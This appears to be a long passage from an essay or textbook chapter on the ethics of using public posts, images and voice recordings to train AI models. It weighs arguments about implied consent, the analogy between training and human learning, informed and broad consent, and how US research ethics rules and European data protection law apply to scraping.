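Some people argue that posting publicly implies permission. In their view, anyone who posts on an open website knows that others may copy the post and accepts this by posting, so a curator may use it until its author objects. The technology writer John Gruber defended this conclusion in 2024, writing that it was fair to exclude public data when its owner asked, rather than include it only when its owner agreed. Mantia wrote his essay in reply.

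Knowing that others may use a public post is weak evidence of accepting that use. Someone who leaves a bicycle unlocked knows that a thief may take it, but hasn't given it away. Implied permission is more plausible where both sides understand a practice and gain from it. Website owners usually let search engines copy their pages because the copying brings them visitors. Solove and Hartzog point out that scraping to extract data for other purposes offers no such benefit.

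Most Twitter users surveyed by the information scientist Casey Fiesler and Nicholas Proferes did not know that researchers study public tweets. Fiesler discusses the survey, published in 2018, in New America's *Should Researchers Be Allowed to Use YouTube Videos and Tweets?* (2019). When asked how they would feel on learning that a study had used their tweets, most were surprised but not all were very upset, and 85% said they would want to read the resulting paper. Fiesler explains that a person may know that anyone can read a tweet and still think of their audience as their 200 followers.

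Those answers are several years old and concern research on tweets, so they can't show what people now expect of AI training. But they are a reason not to assume that everyone who posts has considered and accepted such uses. Fiesler adds that a tweet about a television show is far less personal than one about a medical condition.

Researchers at MIT trained a program called Speech2Face to guess what a speaker looks like from their voice, using YouTube clips that Google researchers had collected for a different project. Their paper showed the face of Nick Sullivan, a cryptographer at the internet company Cloudflare, as a successful example. Sullivan learned of this from a friend. He had signed waivers for some video appearances, but couldn't recall signing one for the video the researchers used. He told New America that notifying everyone in so large a collection would have been difficult,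 but that it would have been polite to tell him or ask his permission before singling him out.

*Don't train your model on my novel* (2025) finds that a sizeable minority of recent novels, across many genres, carry a statement on the copyright page forbidding AI training. The statements probably have no legal force, but a curator who reads one can't claim that the author gave permission by publishing. Some artists have gone further and taken down their online galleries, according to the technology writer White. These authors and artists probably aren't typical of everyone who posts, but a curator can't treat other people's silence as agreement.

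The argument is also weaker for older posts, because people had less warning then than they do now. CommonPool's curators drew on copies of the web going back to 2014, and someone who posted a picture that year could hardly have accepted its use in an image generator.

The argument that posting publicly implies consent fails for people who posted nothing. Hong and colleagues describe a person who found their own medical records in LAION-5B and asked for their removal. One of the dataset's makers replied that the website hosting the images was responsible. A patient whose records are leaked has not consented to their use, no matter who put them online. Creators face the same problem when someone else reposts their work. Mantia observes that people constantly post things they don't own, and that no website makes them prove ownership first.

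### The argument that a model learns as people do

A person may study published works without permission and use what they learn to make new ones. If training a model is the same kind of learning, and similar cases should be treated alike, then developers may also train on published works without permission. The venture-capital firm a16z, which invests in AI companies, warns in *Preserving the Freedom to Learn in AI* that paywalls, terms of service and court orders would turn learning from a public good into a privilege. It says these limits would also restrict people who use AI to read and analyse works.

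Atkinson argues in *If AI Can Pirate the Internet, Why Can't You?* that if companies may download any work they like because their models learn from it, everyone else may do the same in order to learn. But few people accept that students may take textbooks without paying. Human readers are free to learn from a book, but they normally buy or borrow it first. So even if training a model were just like human learning, that would justify training only on copies the developer had obtained properly.

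Artists often say that training is theft, and philosophers have debated whether they are right. Goetze (2024), in *AI Art is Theft*, first rules out some meanings of the word. Scraping differs from a museum robbery because the artist still has the picture. It is also not mainly plagiarism, since image generators seldom reproduce a training picture closely. They often imitate style. For example, users of Stable Diffusion found that adding the name of the Polish artist Greg Rutkowski produced better fantasy scenes. But human artists also imitate one another.

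Goetze's remaining argument is that developers steal artists' labour. It draws on the seventeenth-century philosopher John Locke, who held that people own themselves and therefore their labour, and that when they mix this labour with materials anyone may use, they own the product. Artists make pictures from ideas and techniques that belong to nobody, so they own the pictures. Developers then take the pictures without permission and build a product from them. One artist compared the developers to people who send robots to harvest a farmer's wheat and deliver it to bakers, who then ask why the farmer is angry when bread is just bread.

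Artists, however, also learn from pictures that still belong to other people. In a 2024 article on AI art and theft, the philosopher Shoemaker stresses that artists commonly, and perhaps unavoidably, learn from other artists and imitate features of their style. Bozenhard (2026), in *Inspirational Responsibility, Intellectual Property, and AI Training*, treats this as the central challenge for anyone who wants to restrict training. A property right strong enough to stop a developer from learning from a picture seems strong enough to stop an art student as well. Goetze accepts that this looks like a dilemma in which either nearly all art is theft or none is.

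One of his solutions resembles contextual integrity. Artists share work on the understanding that other people will take inspiration from it, but that understanding doesn't extend to copying millions of pictures to build a generator. A developer therefore has to ask permission, even though an art student does not. This argument is persuasive for pictures posted before artists had heard of image generators, but less obviously so for a picture posted in 2026 by someone who knows that companies train on such pictures. Still, people can know about a practice without accepting it, and the artists' protests are good evidence that many of them don't accept this one.

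Goetze's other response appeals to fairness. A human artist draws on a limited number of works and produces new ones slowly, while a generator draws on millions or billions and can produce pictures fast enough to deprive artists of their living. The gains go to large companies that were already better off. The artists' loss may well be unjust, but it is doubtful that using their pictures without permission is what causes it. Goetze concedes that royalties would not cure it. A generator trained entirely on licensed pictures could put just as many illustrators out of work, as power looms did to weavers even though nobody had taken their cloth. Artists may deserve help in either case, but this part of the argument doesn't establish that a curator needed their consent.

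James McIntyre's *The Right to Restrict AI Training* (2026) contains two further arguments for such a right, which Bozenhard sets out and criticises. In the first, creators have rights like those of a patent holder, which cover more uses of a work than copying. A human learner's right to freedom of thought normally outweighs these rights. A model has no moral status and so no freedom of thought, so creators could restrict training but normally not human learning. McIntyre ends up doubting that creators have such extensive rights. Another difficulty, related to a16z's point about readers, is that the people who build and use models do have freedom of thought, and they may say that the model is a tool for exercising it.

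McIntyre's second argument does not depend on such rights. A gallery may forbid photography and still let visitors look at the pictures. Similarly, a website's owner may block crawlers that collect training data while admitting human readers. This avoids the problem of the art student, who only looks. But it gives the right to the website's owner, and McIntyre relies on artists to negotiate for protection. Bozenhard replies that few artists have such influence over a gallery, let alone a large platform. Meta trains its models on public Instagram and Facebook posts going back to 2007, and in many countries its users have no practical way to opt out. An artist who leaves loses much of their audience. A person who merely appears in someone else's Instagram picture is in an even weaker position, because they have no agreement with the platform to renegotiate.

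Bozenhard distinguishes human from machine learning by what he calls inspirational responsibility, creators' responsibility for how they use other people's work. We can praise James Joyce for what he made of the *Odyssey*, blame a plagiarist, and ask either of them for reasons. A model can't give reasons that it is answerable for, and it makes no sense to blame it for the patterns it extracts. Bozenhard concludes that this difference could justify restricting training without restricting human artists, because creative life depends on people answering for what they borrow.

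Bozenhard has found a real difference, but it doesn't yet give creators a right to refuse. We can't hold a camera responsible for its pictures either, and we hold the photographer responsible instead. We could likewise hold developers responsible for what they put into a training set. Bozenhard considers this reply but worries that responsibility would be spread among too many people. That would make it hard to divide, but it wouldn't mean that nobody is responsible. He also leaves open what property right would follow from his account.

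Lawmakers could create a right that treats model training differently from human learning, without waiting for philosophers to settle whether the two differ. Pasquale, Malone and Ting (2025), in *Copyright, Learnright, and Fair Use*, ask whether creators will share in the value that models produce from their work. Tech Policy Press' *Copyright Law Wasn't Built for the AI Era. We Need Learnright* sets out the resulting proposal, a new exclusive right that would require AI companies to license works before training on them. This right would belong to creators, so it wouldn't help the people their works are about.

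The learning analogy is a poor answer to data subjects. Anyone may look at strangers in the street, but a person remembers only a few of their faces and can't compare a stranger's face with three billion photographs.

### The arguments from tiny contributions and from impossibility

A curator might argue that removing one picture from a collection of billions would make no noticeable difference to a model trained on it, so the picture's maker has no grounds to object to its use or claim payment. Techdirt's *Copyright Licensing For AI Training Won't Make Anything "Fair"* argues that payments for each work would be extremely small because there is so much training data, and that most of the money would stay with collecting societies and publishers.

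The sums are small. Brookings' *The case for consent in the AI data gold rush* (2025) quotes an estimate that the major AI companies had spent about $1 billion on licensing content, roughly 0.1% of what they were expected to spend on AI. Dividing that $1 billion among CommonPool's 12.8 billion images would give about 8 cents per image.

But the same reasoning applies to every picture, so a developer who accepted it each time would owe nothing to anyone for a collection the model couldn't exist without. Similarly, a shop can't excuse overcharging a million customers by a cent each by saying that none of them will miss it. The small payment is a reason to doubt that licensing would support artists, but not a reason to deny them a say. For data subjects, contribution to the model is the wrong measure, because a passport scan may add nothing to a model's abilities and still expose its owner to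 fraud.

A more serious argument is that nobody has a duty to do the impossible, and nobody can contact everyone behind billions of records. At one minute each, writing to 100 million people would take one person about 190 years of uninterrupted work. Defenders of this argument conclude that the curator may go ahead without asking if the dataset also brings large benefits.

One reply to the argument that asking everyone is impossible is that the curator chose the size of the dataset. Being unable to find a car's owner doesn't give me permission to drive it. A curator who can't ask a billion people may be able to ask ten thousand, or use older material whose makers and subjects are dead. Asking also isn't always impossible when researchers say it is. The Facebook researchers had a list of 1,640 names, all at one college, and could have contacted the students. Doing so might have influenced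 what the students posted afterwards, which is a scientific reason for not asking.

The argument against using public posts and pictures without consent is too strong if it rules out all scraping. Solove and Hartzog think that scraping conflicts with nearly every principle of privacy law, but they oppose a ban. Search engines depend on scraping, as do journalists and researchers who investigate powerful companies. A ban would help the largest platforms, which could train on their own users' data while smaller rivals had none. If only some countries banned scraping, models would also learn less about people there.

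A curator who can't obtain consent may still be able to show people consideration by telling them what is happening. "Inform and consent can be pulled apart," Fiesler told New America. But contacting people can also cause problems. Ashley Patterson, an education researcher who studied YouTube videos by biracial people, decided against contacting the makers. Some were under 18, so she would have had to approach their parents first, and the videos spoke candidly about family life to an audience that clearly didn't include parents. She used the videos only after deciding that her research question called for them, not just because they were convenient.

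### The view that the decision is collective

The arguments so far concern what a curator owes each person separately. But individual agreements can't protect people who contributed no data to a model that is used to judge them.

The legal scholar Salomé Viljoen developed this thought in *A Relational Theory of Data Governance* (2021). She distinguishes the vertical relation between a person and the organisation that collects their data from the horizontal relations among people similar enough that data about some supports inferences about others. If a thousand patients share their records, an insurer may learn something about every other patient with the same condition. Paying the thousand, or giving each of them more control, gives the other patients no say in how the data is used. Viljoen concludes that democratic institutions should decide which uses of data are legitimate.

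Indigenous peoples have made a related claim, that a community should have a say over data about its members, land and culture. This is part of the CARE principles (collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics), which the Global Indigenous Data Alliance published in 2019. Under them, if a song belongs to the community, the singer's agreement would not be enough to allow the use of a recording, and neither would an archive having put it online.

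Solove and Hartzog, working from privacy law, propose a collective test. They expect that a rule requiring individual consent would just lead websites to add another "accept" button and sell the data. (Nissenbaum had made a similar objection to online notice and consent in *A Contextual Approach to Privacy Online* (2011), arguing that nobody can understand all the relevant facts when they agree.) They would allow mass scraping of personal data only in the public interest. The scraping must not create an unreasonable risk of harm to individuals, disadvantaged groups or society, and its benefits to them must outweigh the risks and at least match what the scraper gains. Those affected should have a fair part in the decision, and the data should normally keep the legal protections that other personal data has. More efficient offices would not be a sufficient benefit, nor would a promise to keep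 people safe without evidence that the scraping is necessary.

Collective decisions raise the question of who may speak for a group. A patients' association may represent only its most active members, and people who share an inferred trait may not know that they form a group. A majority could also approve a use of pictures that a minority strongly opposes. A sensible curator would therefore treat a group's refusal as an additional reason to stop, but would not let its approval override an individual's objection.

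### Where the arguments agree and where they divide

Some material raises little difficulty on any of these views. A government minister's press release is widely known, its author wants people to repeat it, and using it breaks no one's expectations. Drawings that an artist has expressly released for any purpose, including AI training, also raise little difficulty, provided they don't show private individuals.

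Leaked medical records and scanned passports clearly should not be used without consent. Their owners neither published them nor implied any permission, and a benefit to research can't depend on one particular passport number. Researchers have also used YouTube videos in which people documented their hormone treatment to train a program to recognise transgender people. Almost every consideration counts against this use. The makers were speaking to a different audience, and the program could endanger both them and transgender people who had never posted a video. A strict version of the argument that public data may be used freely would still allow it, because the makers had put the videos online themselves.

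When photographs are openly licensed, only the people pictured are likely to have a complaint, and its strength depends on how the photographs are used. Passers-by in a street photograph may have a strong complaint if a curator adds it to a face-recognition dataset. Their complaint is much weaker if the curator reliably removes the faces and uses the photograph to teach a model what a bicycle looks like.

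The dispute over published novels and illustrations is about the creator's claim. Someone who accepts the analogy between training a model and human learning will see no need for permission to train on a lawfully bought copy. Someone who thinks authors share their work only with human readers will say the developer should have asked. A statement on the copyright page refusing AI training makes that second position much stronger.

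Ordinary forum posts are perhaps the hardest case, because whether they may be used without consent depends on the use. A linguist who counts how often a phrase appears in a million gardening posts barely affects any of the people who wrote them. A company that trains a commercial chatbot on posts from an addiction support group is using words that people wrote for one another, expecting a sympathetic audience, and it could ask the group first.

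## Judging whether an agreement counts as informed consent

A company may want to train a chatbot on posts from an addiction support group's online forum. The members all accepted the forum's terms when they joined, and the forum may have emailed them a privacy notice since. Whether their agreement counts as informed consent depends on the conditions that medical research uses: disclosure, understanding, capacity, voluntariness and freedom to withdraw. It also depends on who agreed and to what, because consent covers only the person who gives it and the use they had in mind.

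### Five agreements that curators rely on

The table applies four of the conditions to agreements that curators commonly cite. It omits capacity because capacity is hard to judge unless the person signs a form in front of a researcher. The operators of a website, for example, can't see whether a child clicked the button to agree.

| Agreement | Disclosure | Understanding | Voluntariness | Withdrawal |
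|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terms of service | Seldom covers the dataset | Rare, as few people read them | Weak if the site has no rival | From the site, but not from copies |
| Creative Commons licence | Covers reuse in general | Likely for copying, doubtful for AI training | Good for the photographer, absent for others pictured | None for copies already made |
| Privacy notice | Partial | Rare | Nobody has made a choice | Depends on the organisation |
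| Silence after notice | Partial | Unknown | Unknown | Only if people learn how to object |
| Signed form | Can be full | A researcher can check it | Good unless the signer depends on the person asking | Possible while the curator controls the data |

People who accept terms of service have at least done something to agree, but few know what they are agreeing to. *Murky Consent* (Solove, 2024) collects studies of online contracts. In one, only one or two of every 1,000 software shoppers opened the licence agreement. In another, making people click an "I agree" box raised readership by only 1%. Even a careful reader couldn't learn much about future datasets, because all 122 leading websites in a third study reserved the right to change their terms. Refusing can also mean losing access to the service. Pistilli and Trevelin describe how Germany's competition authority decided in 2019 that Facebook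 had abused its dominant position by making people accept tracking on other websites and apps as a condition of using the service.

A photographer who chooses a Creative Commons licence has usually made a more deliberate decision to let strangers reuse the picture on set terms. But the licence covers only copyright, so it comes closest to informed consent when the photographer is also the person pictured. Even then, someone who hoped that bloggers would use the picture may never have thought of face recognition. The standard licences are also irrevocable, so the photographer can't recall copies already made.

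A privacy notice is an organisation's account of what it does with personal data, and being able to read it is not the same as agreeing to it. Solove cites an estimate that reading every relevant notice would take a person more than 200 hours a year. Shortening the notices doesn't solve the problem. Barocas and Nissenbaum (2014), in *Big Data's End Run Around Procedural Privacy Protections*, describe a transparency paradox, in which a notice simple enough to follow leaves out the details that matter, and including them would confuse even sophisticated readers. Susser (2019), in *Notice After Notice-and-Consent*, would keep notices anyway, because they are one of the few established ways to find out what organisations do with data. A journalist or regulator can read a notice on behalf of thousands of people who don't.

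Some organisations treat everyone who received a notice and didn't object as having agreed. Solove mentions a survey in which 0.5% of American bank customers had used their right to opt out of some data sharing. It is hard to believe that the other 99.5% had all considered the matter and approved. In *Informed Consent and Genetic Information* (2001), the philosopher Onora O'Neill points out that people who stay silent may not have noticed or understood, may be idle or cynical, or may fear the consequences of objecting. If silence were enough, people would consent to everything they failed to protest against. Silence can mean agreement in a small group where everyone has heard the proposal and knows how to object, such as a choir whose conductor asks whether anyone minds a recording. An email to a million old accounts doesn't meet those conditions.

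An objection counts even when the person couldn't have given valid consent. *Contentment is not consent* (2026), a law article about the liberty of disabled people, explains that refusing requires no particular level of capacity, because the person is only declining to give others a power over them. A curator therefore can't dismiss a twelve-year-old's removal request by saying the child is too young to decide.

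A signed form can meet every condition if the curator writes it for the specific dataset, as Sony AI did for FHIBE, its collection of photographs of people. But signers consent only to what they understood. At Alder Hey, a children's hospital in Liverpool, parents who had agreed to the removal of tissue objected that they had never agreed to the removal of organs. O'Neill (2003) holds in *Some limits of informed consent* that the parents were logically right, even though organs are made of tissue, because people don't consent to everything that follows from what they agreed to if they can't see that it follows. Someone who signs a form for "research on images" may likewise not have agreed to face recognition.

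A participant may misunderstand a consent form even when the curator has explained it carefully. *Consent as a Foundation for Responsible Autonomy* (Singh, 2022) reports a distinction from the philosophy of law between wrongdoing and culpability. A person does wrong by acting without the consent they needed, but is culpable only if they didn't believe they had that consent. By that standard, a curator who believed the participant had consented isn't to blame for the misunderstanding, but still lacks consent and should stop using the data once they learn of the mistake.

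### The consent dilemma

Solove (2013) doubts that better forms would make most agreements about personal data count as informed consent. In *Privacy Self-Management and the Consent Dilemma*, he argues that people can't protect their privacy one agreement at a time because too many organisations want their data. Many harms also come from combining information that different organisations collected over the years, and nobody can judge the possible harm of sharing something without knowing where it will go next.

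The obvious alternative, letting the government decide which uses of data to allow, takes away people's choices even more directly, including those of people who would gladly trade their data for a discount. Solove calls this the consent dilemma.

He proposes treating most agreements of this kind as "murky consent", halfway between consent and its absence. Murky consent would give an organisation only a weak licence to use the data, and regulators could declare the consent invalid. The organisation would have to obtain the agreement appropriately, respect people's reasonable expectations, be loyal to them and not expose them to unreasonable risk. So the support forum couldn't sell its members' posts to a chatbot company just because its terms allowed it, since members wouldn't reasonably expect the sale.

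The evidence for the dilemma comes from shoppers, bank customers and web users, who face far more agreements than they could study. It doesn't show that 200 volunteers in a recording studio would fail to understand a speech project when a researcher spends twenty minutes explaining it. Solove's objection that express consent "doesn't scale" applies to collecting data from everyone, and a curator can answer it by building a smaller dataset.

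### When a few people's agreement affects everyone else

Even a perfectly informed agreement can expose people who refused. Barocas and Nissenbaum give the example of the retailer Target, which wanted to know which of its customers were pregnant. Its analysts worked out what was distinctive about the shopping of the few customers who had used its baby-shower registry, then searched everyone else's records for similar purchases. Barocas and Nissenbaum call this the tyranny of the minority, because what a few people choose to disclose determines what a company can learn about the rest. Refusing also protects a person less as more people agree. Once those who agree are close to a representative sample, a company can infer the missing fact about anyone from easily observed information.

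It wouldn't be practical to ask everyone whom an inference might affect. O'Neill considers a young person whose test shows that they will develop Huntington's disease, an inherited brain disorder. The result also shows that a parent who has no symptoms yet will develop it, though the parent never agreed to a test. But if relatives could veto the test, they could stop the young person from learning about their own health. Doctors also routinely record a patient's family history without asking the relatives, and O'Neill concludes that informed consent can't be necessary for all acceptable medical practice. Protection against unwelcome inferences has to come mainly from limits on what organisations may infer and what they may do with the results.

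### Three problems with consent to AI training

Pistilli and Trevelin argue that models that generate text, images and speech make consent harder still. Their "scope problem" is that people can agree to the use of a recording without being able to foresee what a model trained on it will produce.

The "temporality problem" is that a person consents at one moment, but the effects may never end. Developers find it very hard to remove one person's influence from a trained model. They also keep modifying their models, and one model's outputs can become another's training data. Each modification or reuse weakens the connection between the original permission and the current use.

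Pistilli and Trevelin describe an "autonomy trap", in which a person's free choice now leaves them with fewer choices later. For instance, borrowers who share their financial histories help to build a model that lenders may then use to class them as bad risks and deny them credit.

If valid consent required people to foresee every output, the scope problem would invalidate consent to far more than AI training. Someone who gives a newspaper interview can't foresee what every reader will do with it. O'Neill observes that a description can always include more detail, so fully specific consent is impossible even for surgery. The autonomy trap also has ordinary parallels, since people limit their future choices whenever they sign a lease. The temporality problem is harder to answer. A tenant can move out when the lease ends and a patient can refuse further chemotherapy, but a person whose voice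 was used to train a model often has no comparable way to withdraw.

### Consent as setting aside a particular rule

In *Rethinking Informed Consent in Bioethics* (2007), Manson and O'Neill offer an account of consent that doesn't require full information. People normally have duties not to cut, drug or spy on one another. A patient who consents to an operation waives one of these duties for a particular purpose, so that a surgeon may make an incision that would otherwise be an assault. The patient has to understand what they are waiving and why. How much explanation this takes depends on the procedure. Open-heart surgery takes more than checking a pulse, to use an example from a review of the book, *Neil C. Manson and Onora O'Neill* (2008).

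The waiver account is a good reply to the scope problem. Volunteers can't list every sentence a speech generator might produce, but they can understand a curator's one-sentence explanation that they are giving up the normal expectation that nobody will imitate their voice.

The theory does not make accepting terms of service informed consent, because people who haven't read the terms don't know which rule they are waiving. It also works best where the rules are already clear. Everyone knows that a surgeon may not cut without permission, but people still disagree about what developers may do with a public post, so it is unclear what someone waives by agreeing to "AI training". The 2008 review criticizes the book for including almost no case studies to show how the theory would apply in practice.

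In a 2003 article, O'Neill says she thinks the purpose of consent is to assure people that nobody is deceiving or coercing them, and that this requires easy access to as much further information as they want and an easy way to withdraw. A short form would then be enough if people could also read a fact sheet and ask someone questions. She accepts that some consent can't be reversed once it is acted on, as when a surgeon has removed an appendix. Publishing a dataset is similar, so before people agree, the curator should warn them that withdrawing won't delete copies that others have downloaded.

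### Broad, dynamic and narrow consent

Medical researchers have long dealt with unknown future uses in biobanks, which store blood, tissue and health data for later studies. Specific consent covers one study, and blanket consent covers any use without restriction. Broad consent falls between them. *'It is an entrustment'*, an article on genomic research in sub-Saharan Africa, defines it as permission for future research of any kind with appropriate governance in place. UK Biobank uses this model. *Consent, ethics and genetic biobanks* describes the model as consent to governance. Participants accept an outline of the research aims and trust a committee, which should include some participants, to oversee the studies.

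Critics of broad consent object that nobody can be informed about a study that doesn't exist yet. *Broad consent for biobanks is best* (2019) concedes that broad consent alone gives too little protection. It also requires that someone check whether each new study falls within what participants agreed to, and that the biobank keep telling participants what it is doing.

Many members of the public seem to accept broad consent. *Public attitudes towards consent for the donation of surplus frozen eggs* (2026) describes an experiment in which about 220 people judged whether a woman had validly consented to give eggs to research. On a seven-point scale, they rated her consent 6.5 on average when she had received specific information, 5.8 when the information was broad and 4.9 when she had received none. Even the last score is above the midpoint, so some people may have been judging her right to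 decide about her own eggs more than how well informed she was. The ratings are therefore weak evidence that broad information is enough for informed consent.

Broad consent can work for machine learning only if someone governs how the data is used. When anyone can download a dataset without an access agreement, people who agreed to have their data used for "AI research" have in effect given blanket consent, even if the form was labelled broad consent. A curator who wants to rely on broad consent has to control access and appoint someone with the authority to reject applicants.

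O'Neill suggests that the public first approve the whole system for collecting and using data, which would leave each person with a simpler decision about taking part. Iceland's deCODE genetics project sought consent in these two stages, although critics objected to how its organisers conducted the public stage.

Under dynamic consent, participants use a website or app to decide about new uses as they come up. This helps with the temporality problem, at least for uses that haven't begun. But *Consent as a compositional act* (2024) warns that a website's design can nudge people's choices and that they can pick only from the options the system offers. Frequent requests may also tire people until they stop considering each one. The curator also has to stay in touch for years, which is realistic for a biobank but less so for a student who builds a dataset and then graduates.

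Curators can also make disclosure easier by limiting what the dataset may be used for. A volunteer can quickly understand "testing whether a face detector works in poor light", whereas "developing AI" could mean almost anything. The limit makes the dataset less useful, and it does little to protect volunteers unless the curator can hold later users to it.

### A voice recorded for audiobooks

Suppose an actor records thirty novels for an audiobook publisher, which later licenses the recordings to a company that trains a general speech model. If the publisher owns the copyright in the recordings, the company may have all the copyright permission it needs to use them. But the actor agreed only to narrate novels. Pistilli and Trevelin point out that a model trained on such a voice could imitate the actor spreading hate speech, endorsing a politician or giving financial advice.

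The contract may allow use "in any technology now known or later invented". A court might enforce that clause, but an actor who signed before voice cloning was familiar could hardly have understood that it covered imitation. In Manson and O'Neill's terms, the actor waived the rule against selling recordings of someone's voice, but not the rule against making someone appear to say things they never said. The objection to relying on the clause is weaker if the model only turns speech into text, because it doesn't imitate the actor's voice. The actor could still complain that the company used the recordings for a new purpose without asking or paying.

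The company could fix much of this by going back to the actor. It would have to explain whether the model will generate speech, whether users could make it sound like the actor, which uses the company forbids and how it enforces the ban, how long the permission lasts, and what the company can still do if the actor withdraws. The actor might then allow only synthetic narration. If the publisher threatened to stop hiring anyone who refused, the agreement would not be voluntary, however good the explanation.

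A union can bargain over such terms more effectively than a single narrator can. The American actors' union SAG-AFTRA has made agreements with two voice companies, Replica Studios and Narrativ, that let actors opt in or out and give them some say over how their voices are used. Pistilli and Trevelin think it is unclear how far these agreements can protect actors.

An actor who agrees on fair and clear terms has no complaint about the use they agreed to, but other people may. If a fraudster uses the model to imitate someone's daughter on the phone, the actor's consent does not protect the parent who sends money. The company needs safeguards against such calls even if everyone in its training data gave informed consent.

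### What consent can settle alone

Consent alone can be enough to justify using a person's data when the use mainly affects that person, they understand it, the risk is small and they can still withdraw. For example, if an adult agrees to read 200 sentences aloud for a speech recognition test, after a proper explanation and for a fair fee, the curator needs no further permission to use those recordings for that test.

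Where the risks are greater, someone other than the participant should also examine them. Barocas and Nissenbaum point out that in medicine, a review board judges a study's risks reasonable before any patient sees the consent form. With personal data, a click to agree has often been the only check. O'Neill adds that surgery without a medical purpose may be wrong even if the patient agrees. In the same way, a curator should keep passport numbers out of a public dataset even if volunteers are willing to supply them.

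A project can be unfair even when everyone has given valid consent. In an example from Pistilli and Trevelin, developers train a healthcare model on records from public hospitals, where most patients are poor, and private hospitals then use it to treat wealthier people. Even if every public hospital patient had signed a valid form, they would have taken the privacy risk while other people got the better care.

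## Checking research ethics rules and data protection law

A researcher in the United States who scrapes photographs of people often doesn't need an ethics committee's approval, because the people pictured may not count as research subjects under federal rules. European data protection law protects those people even when the photographs are public, but it often lets a company use the photographs without consent. A curator who follows one set of rules may still break the other.

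### Who counts as a human subject

The Common Rule is a set of regulations on human-subjects research shared by about twenty US federal departments and agencies. It covers research that those agencies conduct or fund. Many universities apply it more widely, but it usually doesn't cover a company that builds a dataset with its own money. Where the rule applies, a committee called an institutional review board (IRB) must approve any study that isn't exempt.

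A living person is a human subject if a researcher obtains information about them by interacting with them, as in an interview or a photo shoot. They are also a human subject if the researcher obtains, uses, studies, analyses or generates "identifiable private information" about them. Information is private if it concerns behaviour in a setting where the person can reasonably expect that nobody is observing or recording. It is also private if the person gave it for a specific purpose and can reasonably expect that it won't become public, as with a medical record. It is identifiable if the researcher knows whose it is or can readily find out.

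A researcher who collects a wedding guest's picture from an open Flickr page never meets the guest, and a university's ethics office will usually conclude that a picture anyone can open isn't private. The guest is then not a human subject, even if the caption names them. Annotators who label the picture may be human subjects, because the researcher deals with them directly. Posts from a closed forum are private, but the people who wrote them also aren't human subjects if the researcher receives the posts without names and can't readily work out who wrote them.

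The rule requires federal agencies to re-examine the meaning of "identifiable" at least every four years. They have good reason to do so because AI agents can now identify some people from text without names.

Even research on human subjects can be exempt from the consent requirement. One exemption covers secondary research, which reuses information collected for another purpose. It applies if the identifiable private information is publicly available, or if the researcher records it so that nobody can readily identify the subjects, doesn't contact them and doesn't try to re-identify them. The rule doesn't define "publicly available". Read literally, the exemption would cover a leaked medical file that anyone can download, though a careful ethics office might well reject that reading.

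If no exemption applies, an IRB can still waive consent. Suppose a researcher wants to follow how patients' symptoms change over several years of posts in a closed forum, which requires keeping the usernames. The board would have to find that:

- the study poses no more than minimal risk, meaning the risks of daily life or a routine examination
- the researcher couldn't practicably do the study without the waiver
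- the researcher couldn't practicably do it without identifiable information
- the waiver won't harm the patients' rights or welfare
- the researcher will tell the patients about the study afterwards, where appropriate.

Researchers and boards mostly argue about what is practicable. A federal advisory committee has advised against deciding this on convenience, cost and speed alone, so a researcher who could message 300 forum members to ask for consent has a weak case for a waiver.

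A further provision bars boards, even in a full review, from counting as research risks the possible long-range effects of applying the knowledge gained. A board could therefore examine whether a face dataset exposes the people in it, but it would have difficulty objecting that police might use the resulting program on other people.

### The dispute over exempting public data

Metcalf and Crawford criticised this approach in *Where are human subjects in Big Data research?* (2016), when the government was revising the Common Rule. The rule is based on the assumption that a study of public information can do its subjects little harm. In data science, they argue, harm often comes from what researchers do with the information, such as combining it with other records or drawing inferences from it. They objected to the rule's favourable treatment of public data, but the final revision kept it.

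One of their examples is a 2016 study of the street artist Banksy, who works under a pseudonym. Researchers in London took the locations of artworks attributed to Banksy, applied a method that police use to estimate where a serial offender lives, and compared the result with addresses linked to a man whom a newspaper had named as Banksy. Every fact they used was public, but the study gave new support to the newspaper's claim. The Common Rule didn't govern the study, but a researcher repeating it in the United States could argue that it involved no private information.

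Metcalf and Crawford also discuss an experiment in which Facebook changed what almost 700,000 users saw in their news feeds to test whether emotions spread between people. Cornell University, where two of the researchers worked, decided that its IRB didn't need to review the study because Facebook had collected the data itself. A university team that receives a scraped dataset from a company can make the same argument.

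There is a good case for the exemption, however. Historians and journalists have long read public records without asking the people named in them. Social scientists have complained for decades that ethics boards designed for drug trials delay harmless interviews, and a board that had to approve every study of public posts would have less time for dangerous studies. If researchers needed consent to study public statements, politicians could refuse it. Metcalf and Crawford themselves describe the harms of data science as unpredictable, so a committee might not foresee them.

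These arguments are convincing for a linguist who counts phrases in gardening posts, but much weaker for a curator who copies billions of records and republishes them, which historians don't do. A better rule would make review depend on what the researcher plans to do, and require it for projects that identify people, infer sensitive traits or release personal records. For now, an exemption letter shows only that the Common Rule doesn't require consent.

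### European law and the three-part test

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, has no general exception for public information. In 2008 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case about a Finnish company that had published the incomes of about 1.2 million people, taken from public tax records. The court held that data protection law covers even files made up entirely of published material. The GDPR can also apply to curators outside the EU who offer services to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour there.

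The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), in which national regulators agree on how to interpret the GDPR, adopted its draft *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026) for public consultation on 7 July. They explain how the GDPR applies to private organisations that scrape material to train models that generate text, images or sound.

Anyone who uses personal data needs one of six legal grounds. Consent is one, but private companies that scrape data usually rely on another, legitimate interest. For example, a company might rely on it to train a chatbot on a public gardening forum. Legitimate interest permits use without consent if three conditions all hold.

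The company must have a legitimate interest. The Court of Justice ruled in 2024 that this interest can be commercial, in a case about the Dutch tennis association, which had sold its members' details to sponsors.

Using the data must also be necessary for that interest. The court pointed out that the tennis association could have asked its members beforehand, which counted against it. The gardening company would have to show that it couldn't get a similar result with less personal data. The EDPB recommends considering synthetic (artificially generated) data, defining precisely what to collect, filtering out unwanted categories, and leaving out websites that typically hold sensitive material or clearly oppose scraping. After collection, the company can filter again and remove or replace identifying details.

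Finally, the interests and rights of the people concerned must not outweigh the company's interest. Gardeners who posted about tomatoes under pseudonyms lose little. Their interests weigh more if the forum also contains home addresses or posts by children, or if members could not reasonably have expected their posts to be used this way. Safeguards count in the company's favour. The EDPB suggests collecting only freely accessible data, deleting or anonymising it early, making it easy to object, and limiting what the model can memorise.

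A court in Cologne applied the test in May 2025, when a consumer group sought an urgent order to stop Meta from training AI on adults' public Facebook and Instagram posts. The court refused. It found no milder method that would work as well, and it gave weight to the fact that Meta had told users and given them a way to object. The ruling is less helpful to a company that scrapes data about people who have no account with it, because it has no easy way to notify them.

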